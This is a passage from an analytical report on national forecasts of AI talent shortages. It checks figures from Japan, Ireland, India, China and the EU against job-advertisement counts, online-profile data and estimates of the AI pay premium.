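Official forecasts often cover far more people than AI professionals. Japan's economy ministry, METI (2026), expects that in 2040 the country will need 7.82 million workers who put AI, robots and similar technology to use but will have 4.43 million, a shortage of 3.39 million. The education ministry, MEXT (2026), reprints METI's table with a note defining these workers as mechanical engineers, IT engineers and people in similar occupations. By this count Japan already had 2.36 million of them in 2022, many of whom must have been doing work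 that had little to do with AI.

News coverage described the missing workers even less precisely. *Japan estimates over 3.3m unfilled jobs requiring AI, robotics skills in 2040* (Kwaak, 2026) attributed the gap to a lack of "AI and/or robotics literacy". Literacy is a tier 0 skill, whereas a mechanical engineer needs a degree or something close to it.

METI also revised its estimate. The first version, reported in China Daily's *Japan projects shortage of 3.26m workers in AI, robotics by 2040* (2025), projected that Japan would need 4.98 million workers and have 1.72 million. Within a year both totals rose by more than 2.7 million. The gap grew only from 3.26 to 3.39 million, but the share of jobs expected to go unfilled fell from 65% to 43%. METI probably widened the group it was counting, because its original supply figure for 2040 was lower than the number it now says were employed in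 2022.

Ireland's best-known number is not a gap at all. The Irish Times' *Almost 50,000 more digital specialists needed by 2030, agency says* (2026) reports on a study by the Expert Group on Future Skills Needs, a government advisory body. Kitson (2026), in *Ireland cannot build a world-class digital economy on domestic talent alone*, gives the figures behind it: Ireland employed about 168,800 digital specialists in 2025 and will want more than 215,000 by 2030. The difference, some 46,000, is growth in demand, and new graduates and immigrants will meet part of it. The group's shortage forecast is up to 5,500 people a year in its baseline scenario and up to 7,700 if growth is high. (Kitson's article is sponsored by emagine, whose representative argues in it for using specialists from abroad.)

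The tender notice for the Expert Group on Future Skills Needs' *Understanding and Forecasting Digital Skills Needs in Ireland to 2030* (2025) covered only "digital specialists". They make up 6.3% of Irish employment, while the OECD estimates that workers with AI skills make up about 1% across its member countries.

Another forecast for the same country and year is nearly twice as high. Trinity College Dublin's *Ireland's IT skills supply insufficient to meet future demand predictions* reports that the ICT (information and communications technology) sector may need "as many as 89,590 new positions" by 2030. That figure comes from the baseline analysis in the underlying study, ThinkBusiness' *Skills Report* (2025), although "as many as" suggests an upper limit. This forecast counts jobs in the ICT sector, while the other counts specialists wherever they work, which may partly explain the difference.

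Forecasts of AI jobs alone are much smaller. Slides from the European Training Foundation (2025), an EU agency, forecast demand for 2,341 AI workers in Ireland over 2025–2030. The forecasters assume that employers will want graduates for 40% of these jobs, or 936, and expect 1,815 graduates, almost twice as many as needed. If employers wanted graduates for more than about 78% of the jobs, there would be a shortage of graduates.

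India's headline figure, a "53–60 per cent talent gap" reported in September 2026, covers both generative AI and cloud computing. It comes from TeamLease Digital, a staffing firm, according to IANS's *Up to 60 pc talent shortage in GenAI, Cloud* (2026). TeamLease analysed 37,000 technology roles and put the gap at about 53% in generative AI and 55–60% in cloud computing. The generative AI figure describes the present more than the future.

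TeamLease also expects demand for generative AI specialists to pass a million roles in 2026, so a 53% gap implies roughly 470,000 qualified people. It reports that two million Indian professionals have had extra training, but only about 300,000 of them have advanced AI skills. The gap would be 70% if only those 300,000 count as qualified, while India would have a large surplus if all two million do. Bain's 2027 figures for India are more than twice TeamLease's for both demand and supply, yet they give almost the same percentage gap.

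### Growth that has to continue for years

McKinsey, another consultancy, expects China to be short of four million AI professionals by 2030. McKinsey's *How businesses can close China's AI talent gap* forecasts that demand will rise from one million people to six million, while universities in China and abroad, together with existing talent, will supply about two million. Asia News Network's *China faces talent shortage amid DeepSeek-fuelled AI jobs surge* dates the McKinsey report to May 2023. McKinsey defines AI professionals as people skilled in building AI products, but its list of the skills companies need also includes cloud computing, cybersecurity and agile product management.

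The summary chart in McKinsey's *China's AI talent gap* calls these people "top-tier talent". But McKinsey found that only 8% of China's existing AI talent had advanced skills such as machine learning, which would be about 80,000 of the original million. Most of the six million must therefore be closer to tier 1 than to tier 2.

China's demand for AI workers would have to grow by about 25% a year to rise sixfold between 2022 and 2030. At 20% a year, China would need 4.3 million AI workers in 2030 and be short 2.3 million. At 15%, the shortage would be about one million.

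Early evidence is mixed. China Daily's *Workforce rides AI wave as new roles emerge* reports that AI job postings on Zhaopin, a large Chinese recruitment site, rose only 3% year on year in the first three quarters of 2025. Postings should be growing far faster if demand is following McKinsey's forecast, although one site's figures also depend on how many employers use it.

Yicai Global's *China's AI Talent Shortage Tops Five Million, Report Says* puts the current shortage above the one McKinsey forecasts for 2030. On McKinsey's path, China's total demand for AI professionals would not reach five million until about 2029, so the two estimates must count different people. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found surprisingly little data on China's AI workforce, with most knowledge coming from sporadic reports by ministries, universities, companies and the press. With so little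 data, forecasters can defend a wide range of estimates.

Japan's forecast spans 18 years, so it is even more sensitive to growth rates. From METI's starting point of 2.36 million workers, demand grows by about 6.9% a year and supply by 3.6%. If supply grew by 5% a year instead, the gap would shrink by more than a third, to 2.1 million.

The demand estimate also assumes that Japan's industrial policy succeeds. METI's *「2040年に向けたシナリオ」の定量化と2040年の就業構造推計について* (2025), the slides for the first version, assumes that domestic investment grows by 4% a year to reach ¥200 trillion, a target that government and business share. On that basis, METI projects that the economy will grow by 1.7% a year after inflation. Without an active industrial policy, it expects investment to grow by 0.7% a year and the economy by 0.1%. The projected shortage of millions of engineers therefore assumes that Japan's industrial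 plans work, and employers would presumably want fewer engineers if they failed.

### Do the forecasts allow for pay, retraining and AI tools?

Bain and McKinsey both propose retraining as a remedy for the gap but don't count retrained workers in the supply they use to calculate it. Bain says the United States may need to retrain up to 700,000 workers and India more than a million, which are roughly the sizes of the two countries' gaps. ThePrint, an Indian news site, quotes Bain partner Saikat Banerjee, who expects Indian openings to be 1.5 to 2 times the available talent and calls for large-scale retraining in the same statement. The numbers make more sense as estimates of how many people need training than as predictions of unfilled jobs. Neither consultancy lowers its estimate of the gap to account for higher pay, although Bain reports that pay for AI skills has risen by 11% a year since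 2019. They also don't reduce their estimates of demand to account for AI tools that let fewer engineers do the same work.

The model behind METI's forecast, described in *AI・ロボット技術の進展と2040年産業構造の推計* (Fukao, 2025), estimates the effect of AI and robots on employment by industry and by occupation. METI concludes that these technologies and retraining will lower the demand for labour enough to avoid a large overall shortage, even as the number of workers falls from 67 million to 63 million.

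Within that total, however, METI projects a surplus of 4.37 million office clerks, more than the shortage of 3.39 million AI and robot workers. Retraining about three-quarters of the surplus clerks would match the shortage in number. Many could not become mechanical or software engineers, but some could, and others could do the less technical work. METI also projects that wages will rise by 3.3% a year, but that is an average for the whole economy, so it doesn't show whether a bigger rise for engineers would draw more people into the field.

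Mitsubishi Research Institute expects Japan to be short of 1.9 million workers across all jobs in 2035, according to 2023 estimates reported in Shingaku Soken's *社会が求める理工系人材とは誰か* (2026). The forecast assumes that digital technology, including generative AI, will reduce the number of workers needed by 9.7 million. The shortage would disappear if that reduction were 20% larger and double if it were 20% smaller.

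The Irish forecast of 89,590 new positions takes a simpler approach. Its researchers acknowledge that AI may automate some of the work, but assume that faster growth will make up for any jobs lost. They could be right, since cheaper software may lead firms to order more of it, but the forecast would be too high if AI tools saved more work than the growth created.

### Checking forecasts against what happened

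A forecast of a worker shortage is hard to check even after its date has passed. By then, employers who could not find an engineer have paid more, trained someone or dropped the project. Employment statistics count only people who got jobs, so forecasts of employment are easier to check.

The European Union wants to have 20 million ICT specialists in work by 2030, but Eurofound, the EU's agency on working conditions, expects it to fall five million short (*EU set to miss ICT employment targets*). The EU had 10.45 million in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *EU ICT workforce grows to 10.45 million in 2025, Eurostat says*. If that number keeps growing at the recent rate of 7–8% a year given by Hurley (2026) in *IT sector in focus*, it will reach about 15 million in 2030, which matches Eurofound's forecast. Reaching the target would take growth of 14% a year.

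The missing five million are a shortfall against a political goal. Blank and Stigler did not count this kind of gap as a shortage, and employers may never have wanted that many people. Even the forecast of 15 million may be too high, because growth in 2025 was slower than in the boom years of 2020 and 2021. Hurley does report that employers have trouble hiring, especially for senior jobs and in specialised fields such as AI and cybersecurity.

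Irish forecasters have lowered one estimate of demand for AI workers. The European Training Foundation's slides include an earlier forecast of 2,507 workers for the years up to 2025, compared with 2,341 in the later one. Both forecasts assume a constant flow of graduates, and their graduate totals work out to 363 a year if the earlier forecast covers four years and the later one five. If so, expected demand fell by a quarter, from about 627 workers a year to 468. According to the slides, the cut reflects lower projections from Cedefop, the EU agency that forecasts demand for skills.

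Ireland also shows how quickly a trend can reverse. SOLAS, the state agency for further education and training, found that employment of programmers and software developers fell in 2023 to its 2021 level, though it stayed far above its pre-pandemic level. Employers obtained 2,500 fewer new work permits for the occupation than in 2022. A forecast that extended the growth of the previous two years would have been wrong within a year, although SOLAS still listed software developers as a shortage occupation.

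In the neighbouring field of cybersecurity, the industry group Cyber Ireland and the training body Cyber Skills estimated in 2022 that Ireland's workforce could pass 17,000 by 2030 (Silicon Republic, *Ireland could grow its cybersecurity workforce to 17,000 by 2030*, 2022). Cyber Ireland put the number at about 8,000 in 2024, so the workforce would have to grow by more than 13% a year for six years to reach 17,000. The estimate depended on finding enough qualified people, so a low total in 2030 could mean that too few people trained for the work or that employers wanted fewer than expected.

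## What job advertisements and online profiles show

Websites carry tens of millions of job advertisements each year, which show what employers want now. Researchers use them to estimate how many AI jobs employers are trying to fill, and use online career profiles to estimate how many workers could do those jobs. Both kinds of data describe AI work well, but they are much weaker evidence of a shortage because an advertisement does not show whether anyone suitable applied.

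### How to count an AI vacancy

Most counts of AI job advertisements rely on Lightcast, a company formerly called Burning Glass Technologies, which collects advertisements from thousands of job boards and company websites. Lightcast removes duplicates and extracts the skills each employer asks for. Researchers then count the advertisements that match their list of AI skills.

The share of job advertisements counted as asking for AI skills depends largely on which skills are on the list and whether one match is enough. Some OECD researchers require two skills from different parts of the field, so an advertisement that mentions two kinds of neural network does not count unless it also mentions something else, such as computer vision (Bardak, 2026, *Changing landscape of skills in the age of AI*). In an American study that Bardak cites, Acemoglu and colleagues found strictly technical AI skills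 in 0.5% of advertisements in 2018, and in 0.7% once they added data science to the list.

The lists of skills used to identify AI vacancies also grow. Lightcast's *The Stanford AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the company added 24 skills, including a group for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves), bringing its total to more than 300. The list includes AI ethics and governance, as Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* notes, so a lawyer's job can be counted as an AI vacancy.

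Three counts for the United States in 2025 differ by a factor of almost two. They come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review of the field; Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed; and *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future* by Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues (2026), an IMF study that Bardak summarises.

| Who counted | What they looked for | Share of American advertisements |
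|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | At least one skill on Lightcast's list | 2.6% |
| Indeed Hiring Lab | Any of a set of AI keywords (end of 2025) | 4.2% |
| Jaumotte and colleagues | Skills in building AI or in using AI tools | Almost 5% |

Stanford HAI and the IMF team both used Lightcast's data, so the gap between their figures comes mostly from which skills they counted as AI skills. About half of the IMF team's AI vacancies listed only skills in using tools such as ChatGPT. The other half, roughly 2.5% of all advertisements, listed skills in building AI.

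Even Stanford HAI's narrower count probably includes many tier 0 jobs. Stanford HAI counted 170,881 AI vacancies in California, 17.18% of the national total, which implies about 995,000 nationwide. Only 258,674 of the nationwide vacancies, or 26%, mentioned Python, the programming language that most AI engineers use. Some employers will have left it out because it seemed obvious, but that is unlikely to explain its absence from about three-quarters of the vacancies.

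### Europe's AI vacancies

The most detailed European count is in the study by interface that introduced the three tiers of AI skill. The researchers searched 71.6 million advertisements from 30 countries, posted between May 2023 and April 2024, for 251 AI skills. About 0.6 million, or 0.9%, mentioned at least one. The researchers assigned each skill to a tier and placed each job in the tier of the most advanced skill its advertisement mentioned.

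Britain had 168,000 AI vacancies, Germany 102,000 and France 88,000, together 57% of the total. AI vacancies made up the largest share of all advertisements in Portugal and Cyprus, at more than 3% each, followed by Luxembourg, Romania and Ireland, with more than 2%. France was near the bottom, with less than 0.5%.

Most of Cyprus's AI vacancies are in tier 0, which largely explains its position. Its employers seek people who can use AI much more often than people who can build it. Portugal's high share is better evidence of demand for AI professionals, because about 62% of its AI vacancies are in tier 1. Relative demand for advanced engineers is strongest in the Netherlands and Austria, where more than a third of AI vacancies are in tier 2.

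France's low share is largely due to the high total number of French advertisements in the data. If 88,000 is less than 0.5% of them, there must have been more than 17.6 million, about a quarter of the European total in a country with about an eighth of the population. Lightcast may collect advertisements more thoroughly in France or remove fewer duplicates there. AI World's *27 paces* (2026), which also uses Lightcast, reports a little over 60,000 AI vacancies in France in 2025. Stanford HAI puts the French share for that year at 0.99%, which implies only about 6 million advertisements in all. Stanford HAI warns that Lightcast revises its past counts, which is a likelier explanation for the drop than French employers posting two-thirds fewer jobs in under two years. The French share therefore seems to have doubled while the number of AI vacancies fell by almost a third, and neither change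 is reliable evidence about the French labour market.

AI skills are requested in 4.3% of advertisements for computing specialists and 0.6% of other advertisements. But there are so many more jobs outside computing that they make up almost two-thirds of AI vacancies (389,000 of 623,000). Tier 1 is the largest group both in computing and outside it. Among computing jobs, tier 2 is the second largest and grew fastest over the twelve months, while in other occupations tier 0 is the second largest and tier 1 grew fastest. These figures suggest that a bank looking for an analyst with some machine learning skills is a more typical AI employer than a laboratory that trains large models.

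### Setting jobs against people

To learn whether workers' skills match the jobs, interface used 659 million online career profiles collected by Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, and identified about 1.6 million people worldwide as the technical AI workforce. It then drew a random sample of 1,000 of them in each country and used a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to assign each profile a tier. The advertisement and profile data overlap in 19 countries, and the shares below are averages across those countries.

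| Tier | Share of AI vacancies | Share of AI workers |
|---|---|---|
| 2: advanced engineers and researchers | 24% | 15% |
| 1: software and data professionals | 47% | 63% |
| 0: able to use AI but not build it | 29% | 22% |

The researchers conclude that tiers 0 and 2 are undersupplied, but their comparison cannot support that conclusion for tier 0. An advertisement for a marketing specialist who uses AI-powered software would count as a tier 0 vacancy. The specialist would probably not count as a tier 0 worker, however, because the sample included only people whom interface had already identified as part of the *technical* AI workforce. The appendix lists several limitations of the method, but not this one. The number of ordinary users of AI tools left out could be very large. Bardak cites a 2024 Cedefop survey in which close to one in three European workers used AI tools in their regular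 work.

Leaving out tier 0 makes the comparison fairer and makes tier 2 look scarcer. Tier 2 then accounts for 34% of vacancies for AI professionals (24 out of 71) but 19% of AI professionals (15 out of 78).

That gap is real only if the language model sorted people correctly. Interface tested it on 100 profiles that people had already classified by hand, and it got 80 right. The 20% error rate is larger than the nine-point gap in the table, so the result depends on which mistakes the model made. If it sent a tenth of each group to each of the wrong tiers, the true share of tier 2 would be about 7%, and advanced engineers would be much scarcer than they look. If all its errors were tier 2 engineers placed in tier 1, the true share would be 35%, and advanced engineers would be plentiful. Neither extreme is likely, but a vague profile could easily make a deep learning engineer look like an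 ordinary software developer, and such errors would exaggerate the scarcity.

Interface also divided the number of AI workers by the number of vacancies. Many countries had about one worker per vacancy in tier 1, but fewer than one for every two vacancies in tiers 0 and 2. Finland had about seven tier 1 workers per vacancy. Interface warns that the ratio does not measure shortage, because many of the workers are not looking for a job and many of the vacancies were open for only part of the year.

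Interface counted people once, in April 2024, but counted vacancies over twelve months. If it had counted vacancies over six months, it would have found about half as many, and every ratio of people to vacancies would have roughly doubled. Staff turnover also distorts the ratio. When an engineer leaves one bank for another, the first bank advertises the job and may hire someone from a third, which then advertises too. A country whose engineers change jobs often will have many vacancies per engineer, even if it has enough engineers. The study's conclusion still refers to a "shortage of deep AI expertise", a stronger claim than its own warning supports.

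### The share of workers with AI skills

Online profiles are one way to count AI workers. *The supply, demand and characteristics of the AI workforce across OECD countries* (Green and Lamby, 2023) uses official employment statistics instead. These give the number of software developers in a country but not the share who work on AI, so the paper estimates that share from American job advertisements.

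In 2019, 4.9% of American advertisements for software and application developers asked for at least one AI skill. Green and Lamby assumed that 4.9% of these developers in every country had AI skills, so a country with 200,000 of them would have 9,800 AI workers in that occupation. They repeated the calculation for every occupation, using the American share for each, and added up the results to estimate a country's AI workforce.

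On average, 0.34% of workers in the OECD countries studied had AI skills in 2019, up from 0.07% in 2011. (The paper's abstract gives "less than 0.3%", which does not match its results.) The paper treats even 0.34% as an upper bound, since American employers ask for AI skills more often than employers elsewhere.

Green and Lamby's method uses the same proportions for every country, so its estimates differ only because countries have different mixes of occupations. Britain, Finland and Sweden rank highest because many people there work in technical jobs. Spain and Portugal rank near the bottom, although Portugal is first in interface's ranking of job advertisements and Spain is fourth in Stanford HAI's for 2025. Growth since 2019 may explain some of the difference. But if Portugal's software industry worked on AI more than America's does, the method could not detect it. A country's rank therefore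 depends heavily on the method used.

The same paper contains the best-known evidence against a shortage. The number of AI workers grew by 63% between 2017 and 2019, compared with 3% for all workers, and their average weekly hours rose slightly while everyone else's fell. Yet their hourly pay rose by only 7%, compared with 9% for workers in general. If employers had been competing for too few people, pay should have risen faster. Green and Lamby therefore cautiously suggest that supply may have been keeping up with demand.

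This evidence is weaker than it looks because Green and Lamby averaged the pay of whole occupations, giving more weight to those whose advertisements mention AI most, instead of measuring the pay of AI workers. If one developer in twenty has AI skills, doubling AI engineers' salaries would barely change the average. The 63% growth figure is similarly weak because it mostly reflects a rise in the share of American advertisements that mention AI. The figures also stop in 2019, three years before ChatGPT's release.

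The OECD's *Individuals need a wide range of skills to thrive in digital societies*, a chapter of its *Skills in the AI age* (2026), gives a larger number, about 1%, without citing a source. Readers could easily attribute it to Green and Lamby, because the next sentence cites them on how fast the share has grown. Another OECD publication cites Green and Lamby for "less than 1%", which is true of 0.34%, and someone may later have changed "less than" to "about". The claim about growth is also out of date, because the chapter reports that the share has almost tripled in less than a decade, but Green and Lamby were describing the years from 2012 to 2019.

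The 1% may still be roughly right. The share would have reached it by 2026 if it had grown by 17% a year since 2019, which is slower than the growth Green and Lamby measured. Surveys of workers also give higher figures than advertisements do. In Cedefop's 2021 survey, which Bardak reports, 7% of European employees wrote computer code in their main job, and 18% of those used AI methods, which is about 1.3% of all employees. However, people describing their own work may define AI too broadly.

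Bardak puts the AI workforce at 0.3% to 5% of employment. The upper figure appears to be the IMF team's share of American advertisements, not of workers. Expanding firms and jobs with high turnover produce many advertisements, and AI skills are common in both.

### Countries and sectors in 2025

The OECD paper *Emerging trends in AI skill demand across 14 OECD countries* found that AI vacancies made up less than 1% of all job advertisements in the years up to 2022. The best recent comparison comes from Stanford HAI, which publishes Lightcast's figures for 2025.

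Singapore has the highest share of AI-related job advertisements, at 4.7%, ahead of Hong Kong, Luxembourg and Spain. The share is 2.9% in Poland, 2.8% in Sweden, 1.8% in Australia, 1.0% in the Netherlands and 0.4% in Croatia. The published charts leave out China, India and Japan, which feature in many of the largest shortage forecasts.

Among the places with figures from both sources, the ones where ManpowerGroup found the most hiring difficulty tend to have the fewest AI vacancies.

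| Country or territory | AI vacancies, share of advertisements in 2025 | Employers reporting any hiring difficulty, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 3.5% | 66% |
| Canada | 3.0% | 71% |
| United States | 2.6% | 69% |
| United Kingdom | 1.9% | 73% |
| Germany | 1.1% | 83% |
| France | 1.0% | 74% |

Six places are too few to establish a rule, and employers who have little hope of finding engineers may advertise fewer jobs for them. But if a shortage of AI professionals explained why so many German employers struggle to hire, AI jobs should make up more than one in ninety German job advertisements.

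Sectors differ far more in their AI vacancies than in the hiring difficulty that ManpowerGroup found.

| American sector | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 7.8% | 13.2% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 4.4% | 6.5% |
| Finance and insurance | 3.3% | 5.3% |
| Manufacturing | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| Education | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Public administration | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| Retail | 1.0% | 1.7% |
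| Transport and warehousing | 0.8% | 1.3% |

Competition for AI professionals is likely to be fiercest in the sectors that include software companies, consultancies and banks. Public bodies post few AI vacancies, perhaps because they need few AI professionals or because they have stopped advertising for people they cannot afford.

Australia shows the same gap between government and business, but its figures come from Indeed and are much higher. Williams (2026), in *AI mentions rise in Australian job ads, Indeed says*, reports that 6.2% of Australian advertisements mentioned AI in early 2026, compared with 2.7% in the public sector. Lightcast's national figure for 2025 was less than a third of Indeed's, probably because Indeed counts any mention of AI. Only 8.5% of Australian employers had posted an advertisement that mentioned AI, so all the visible demand comes from a small minority of firms.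 The rest cannot be short of AI professionals in the sense of having advertised for them and failed to hire them.

### Two waves of demand

AI vacancies have risen in two waves. In the United States, Indeed Hiring Lab's measure climbed from mid-2020 to early 2022 as employers looked for data scientists and machine learning specialists, fell when they hired fewer of them, and rose again from mid-2023 as demand grew for generative AI skills. AI World likewise found that the number of AI vacancies in many EU countries peaked in 2022. The first wave consisted largely of tier 1 and tier 2 jobs, while the second includes many jobs for people who only use AI tools.

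AI's share of job advertisements has kept rising. In Poleg's *AI job postings by country*, which charts Indeed's data up to the end of July 2026, the share had risen in every country shown, with Canada highest. A rising share does not always mean more AI jobs. If AI advertisements stay at 2,000 while all advertisements fall from 100,000 to 80,000, the share rises from 2% to 2.5%. This matters in Europe, where Indeed Hiring Lab's *European Labour Market Trends* (2026) reports falling numbers of advertisements across occupations and a general rise in mentions of AI.

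Over a longer period, demand in some large European economies has grown quite slowly. *How AI reshapes skill demand in European firms* (2026), a brief from the Luxembourg research institute LISER, covers more than 75 million advertisements in Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg. The number requiring AI skills rose by 29% between 2018 and 2023, or about 5% a year. An education system should be able to keep pace with that growth. In Poland, by contrast, AI World counted about 550 AI vacancies in 2018 and 56,000 in 2025, although better coverage of Polish websites must account for some of the increase.

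Employers also put "AI" in the titles of jobs that existed long before it. Indeed Hiring Lab counted the kinds of job for which at least five advertisements in a quarter had AI in the title. In the United States there were 264 in early 2022, 159 a year later and 822 in early 2026, or about one kind of job in twelve. Germany had 288 and Britain 160. Outside Spain, more than half were not technology jobs. American examples include "Physical Therapist (AI Documentation)", which asks a physiotherapist to write notes with an AI tool, and "Real Estate Agent – AI Lead System Included", which offers the agent an AI tool as a perk. Some employers may mention AI to look innovative, according to Indeed.

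### How long jobs stay open

How long a job stays open is better evidence of scarcity than the number of jobs advertised. Suppose employers in two countries each post 1,000 AI vacancies a month. In the first country, they fill each job in two weeks, so about 500 are open at any time. In the second, they take six months, so 6,000 are open. The yearly count of vacancies is 12,000 in both countries, although only the second has trouble filling jobs.

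Lightcast records when advertisements appear and when they close, so researchers could compare how long AI vacancies and vacancies for similar jobs stay open. Interface and Stanford HAI published counts of advertisements instead. Closing dates would not reliably show when a job was filled, because an employer may take down an advertisement after hiring someone, giving up or cutting the budget, and some firms leave one up all year to collect applications. AI jobs may also take longer to fill merely because employers hold more interviews. A fair test would compare AI vacancies with other engineering vacancies at the same firm and the same pay.

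### Coding agents

AI coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, could raise or lower demand for AI professionals. Companies need people to build and manage agents but may need fewer people to write ordinary code.

Job advertisements show the first effect. In the United States, 151 AI vacancies mentioned "agentic AI" in 2024 and 16,541 did in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Lightcast's *Four Takeaways from the 2026 Stanford AI Index* reports that nearly 90,000 American advertisements asked for any skill related to agentic AI, up more than 280% in a year and equal to about one AI vacancy in eleven. Many of these jobs probably went to software engineers who had learned a new tool, since almost nobody could have had years of experience with it.

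The second effect is on employment, mainly among the young. Stanford HAI reports that the number of American software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since 2024. Jaumotte and colleagues link the spread of AI skills to lower employment in occupations highly exposed to AI where it does little to support workers, which they see as a particular problem for young people. Neither finding separates the effect of coding agents from other causes. Software companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, and beginners tend to suffer first when firms stop hiring. In Stanford HAI's survey data for 2025, fewer than a tenth of organisations had deployed AI agents in almost every business function.

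Demand for programming skills in AI jobs had not fallen by 2025. The number of American AI vacancies that mention Python grew by nearly 30% that year, although it may have grown more slowly than AI vacancies as a whole. Employers most likely want more engineers who can direct AI tools and fewer beginners whose work those tools can do. If so, the same technology could be leaving computing graduates unemployed and posts for senior AI engineers unfilled. If firms keep hiring fewer beginners, they will have fewer experienced engineers to choose from in five or ten years.

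## Whether pay has risen as a shortage would predict

If AI professionals are scarce, their pay should be rising faster than pay for similar work. Blank and Stigler applied this test to engineers. A large pay gap at one moment is weak evidence of a shortage. Airline pilots, for example, earn more than bus drivers even in years when airlines have all the pilots they want.

Commentary on AI pay often attributes the premium for AI skills to a shortage without checking whether the premium has grown. In the World Economic Forum's *These 3 charts show how AI is affecting wages, job quality* (2026), for example, a researcher at the University of Oxford presents a 23% premium in Britain as the result of a "global skills shortage". A premium of that size could be old and stable, or even shrinking. Finding out whether it has grown requires a sound way of measuring it.

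### How to estimate an AI pay premium

An AI pay premium is the extra pay for a job that asks for AI skills over an otherwise similar job that does not. The main difficulty in measuring it is deciding which jobs are otherwise similar. Suppose a bank and a supermarket chain post these 30 invented advertisements.

| Job | Advertisements | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| Bank developer, AI skills | 8 | $105,000 |
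| Bank developer, no AI skills | 4 | $100,000 |
| Supermarket developer, AI skills | 2 | $63,000 |
| Supermarket developer, no AI skills | 6 | $60,000 |
| Supermarket clerk, no AI skills | 10 | $40,000 |

AI jobs pay $96,600 on average and all other jobs pay $58,000, a raw premium of 67%. But the AI jobs are developer jobs, while the others include clerks. Developer jobs without AI skills pay $76,000 on average, which reduces the premium to 27%. Most of the AI jobs are also at the bank, which pays everyone more. Among developers at the same employer, the premium is 5%.

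Researchers use regression to make the same adjustment for millions of advertisements at once. They estimate how the logarithm of pay varies with AI skills while holding constant whatever else they can observe, such as occupation, region and education. A coefficient of 0.23 on AI skills means that pay is about 26% higher, since e^0.23 ≈ 1.26, although researchers usually report it as 23%.

Estimates of the AI pay premium tend to be too high when they use few controls, but very detailed controls can make them too low. If a clerk learns machine learning and becomes a developer, the higher pay of the new occupation is part of what the skill is worth, but a comparison within occupations leaves it out. And if every advertisement for a machine learning engineer asks for AI skills, that occupation has no advertisements without them for comparison.

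### Estimates from 2% to 62%

*The Demand for AI Skills in the Labor Market* (Alekseeva, Azar and colleagues, 2021) found a large pay premium for AI skills in job advertisements from 2010 to 2019, before the generative AI boom.

The 23% figure for Britain comes from *Skills or Degree?* by Bone, Ehlinger and Stephany (2023), who later extended their data to eleven million advertisements posted between 2018 and mid-2024. AI jobs offered around £50,000 and the average job slightly less than £30,000, a raw gap of about 75%. The gap fell to 23% after controlling for year, region, industry, occupation, education and experience. However, the occupation control is crude, with only nine groups, one of which puts software developers together with nurses and teachers. The study doesn't control for employer, and only about 39% of the advertisements gave a salary.

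A newer American estimate is higher. In *Pay and Beyond*, Castaneda, Bone and Stephany (2026) used a sample of ten million job advertisements and put the premium at almost 30% by the end of 2025. Their pay regressions control for industry, state, education and experience, but not for occupation or employer.

Jaumotte and colleagues at the IMF made a much closer comparison, using American and British advertisements from 2020 to 2024. They compared jobs in the same year, county, detailed industry and detailed occupation that listed the same number of skills. Matching the number of skills matters because British AI advertisements list 15 or 16 on average and others about five, so part of the 23% may be pay for a more demanding job.

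Job advertisements that asked for at least one "new" skill, meaning one that was rare in advertisements in 2010 and 2011 and has since spread, offered 3% to 3.4% more. For AI skills in Britain, the premium was 7.5% to 8%, whether the job involved building AI or only using it. American employers offered over 8% more for skills in building AI but only about 2% more for skills in using it, slightly less than for new skills unrelated to AI. In the United States, then, pay shows little sign of a scarcity of AI-literate workers and a clearer sign of one in tiers 1 and 2.

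At the other extreme, PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) gives a pay premium of 61.9% for 2025, averaged over 16 sectors. Within each sector, it compares average pay in all advertisements that list an AI skill with average pay in all those that do not, without allowing for education, experience or location. PwC illustrates the premium with two lawyers, only one of whom has AI skills, but its method does not compare such pairs.

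| Study | Advertisements | What the comparison holds constant | AI pay premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC | Six continents, 2025 | Sector | 62% |
| Castaneda and colleagues | United States, end of 2025 | Industry, state, education, experience | Almost 30% |
| Bone and colleagues | Britain, 2018 to mid-2024 | Industry, region, education, experience, nine occupation groups | 23% |
| Jaumotte and colleagues | Britain, 2020–2024 | Detailed industry and occupation, county, number of skills | 7.5–8% |
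| Jaumotte and colleagues | United States, 2020–2024 | The same | Over 8% for building AI, about 2% for using it |

The estimates get smaller when the jobs being compared are more alike, just as the estimates for the bank and the supermarket did. Differences in country and period explain some but not most of the spread. Castaneda and colleagues also cite a British study that estimated the premium for AI and cybersecurity skills at around 9%, close to the IMF team's figure. These results suggest that a typical employer pays perhaps a tenth more for AI skills in the same kind of job, and that the rest of the larger estimates reflects which firms want those skills and for which jobs.

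PwC's sector results fit this reading. The premium is 118% in consumer markets, where most other jobs are low-paid shop work, and 16% in government. In the British edition, PwC suggests that high premiums in such sectors reflect specialised, high-value jobs, which is a reason not to treat 118% as what the skill alone adds to pay.

### AI skills and degrees

Bone and colleagues also compared AI skills with qualifications. Advertisements that asked for a bachelor's degree offered 8% more pay than those with no stated requirement, a master's 13% and a doctorate 33%. An AI skill, at 23%, seems to be worth more than a master's degree. But only about 12% of ordinary advertisements mention a qualification. Many of the rest are presumably for jobs that graduates do anyway, which raises pay in the comparison group and makes degrees look less valuable. Someone with a bachelor's degree also couldn't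 expect a 23% rise after a short AI course, because AI advertisements list many other requirements.

The same researchers report that the share of AI job advertisements requiring formal education fell from 36% in 2018 to about 31% in 2023. Employers often relax their requirements when they cannot find enough people. American hospitals did so in the pandemic, when the share of advertisements for critical-care nurses that required a bachelor's degree fell from 35% to 23% in a year. A shortage could also explain the drop in education requirements for AI jobs.

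The fall in degree requirements could also come from a change in the kinds of jobs that mention AI. If employers start asking for an AI skill in marketing posts that never required a degree, the average requirement falls even though no employer has lowered its standards. Employers still ask for formal education almost three times as often in AI advertisements as in others.

### Pay is not the whole offer

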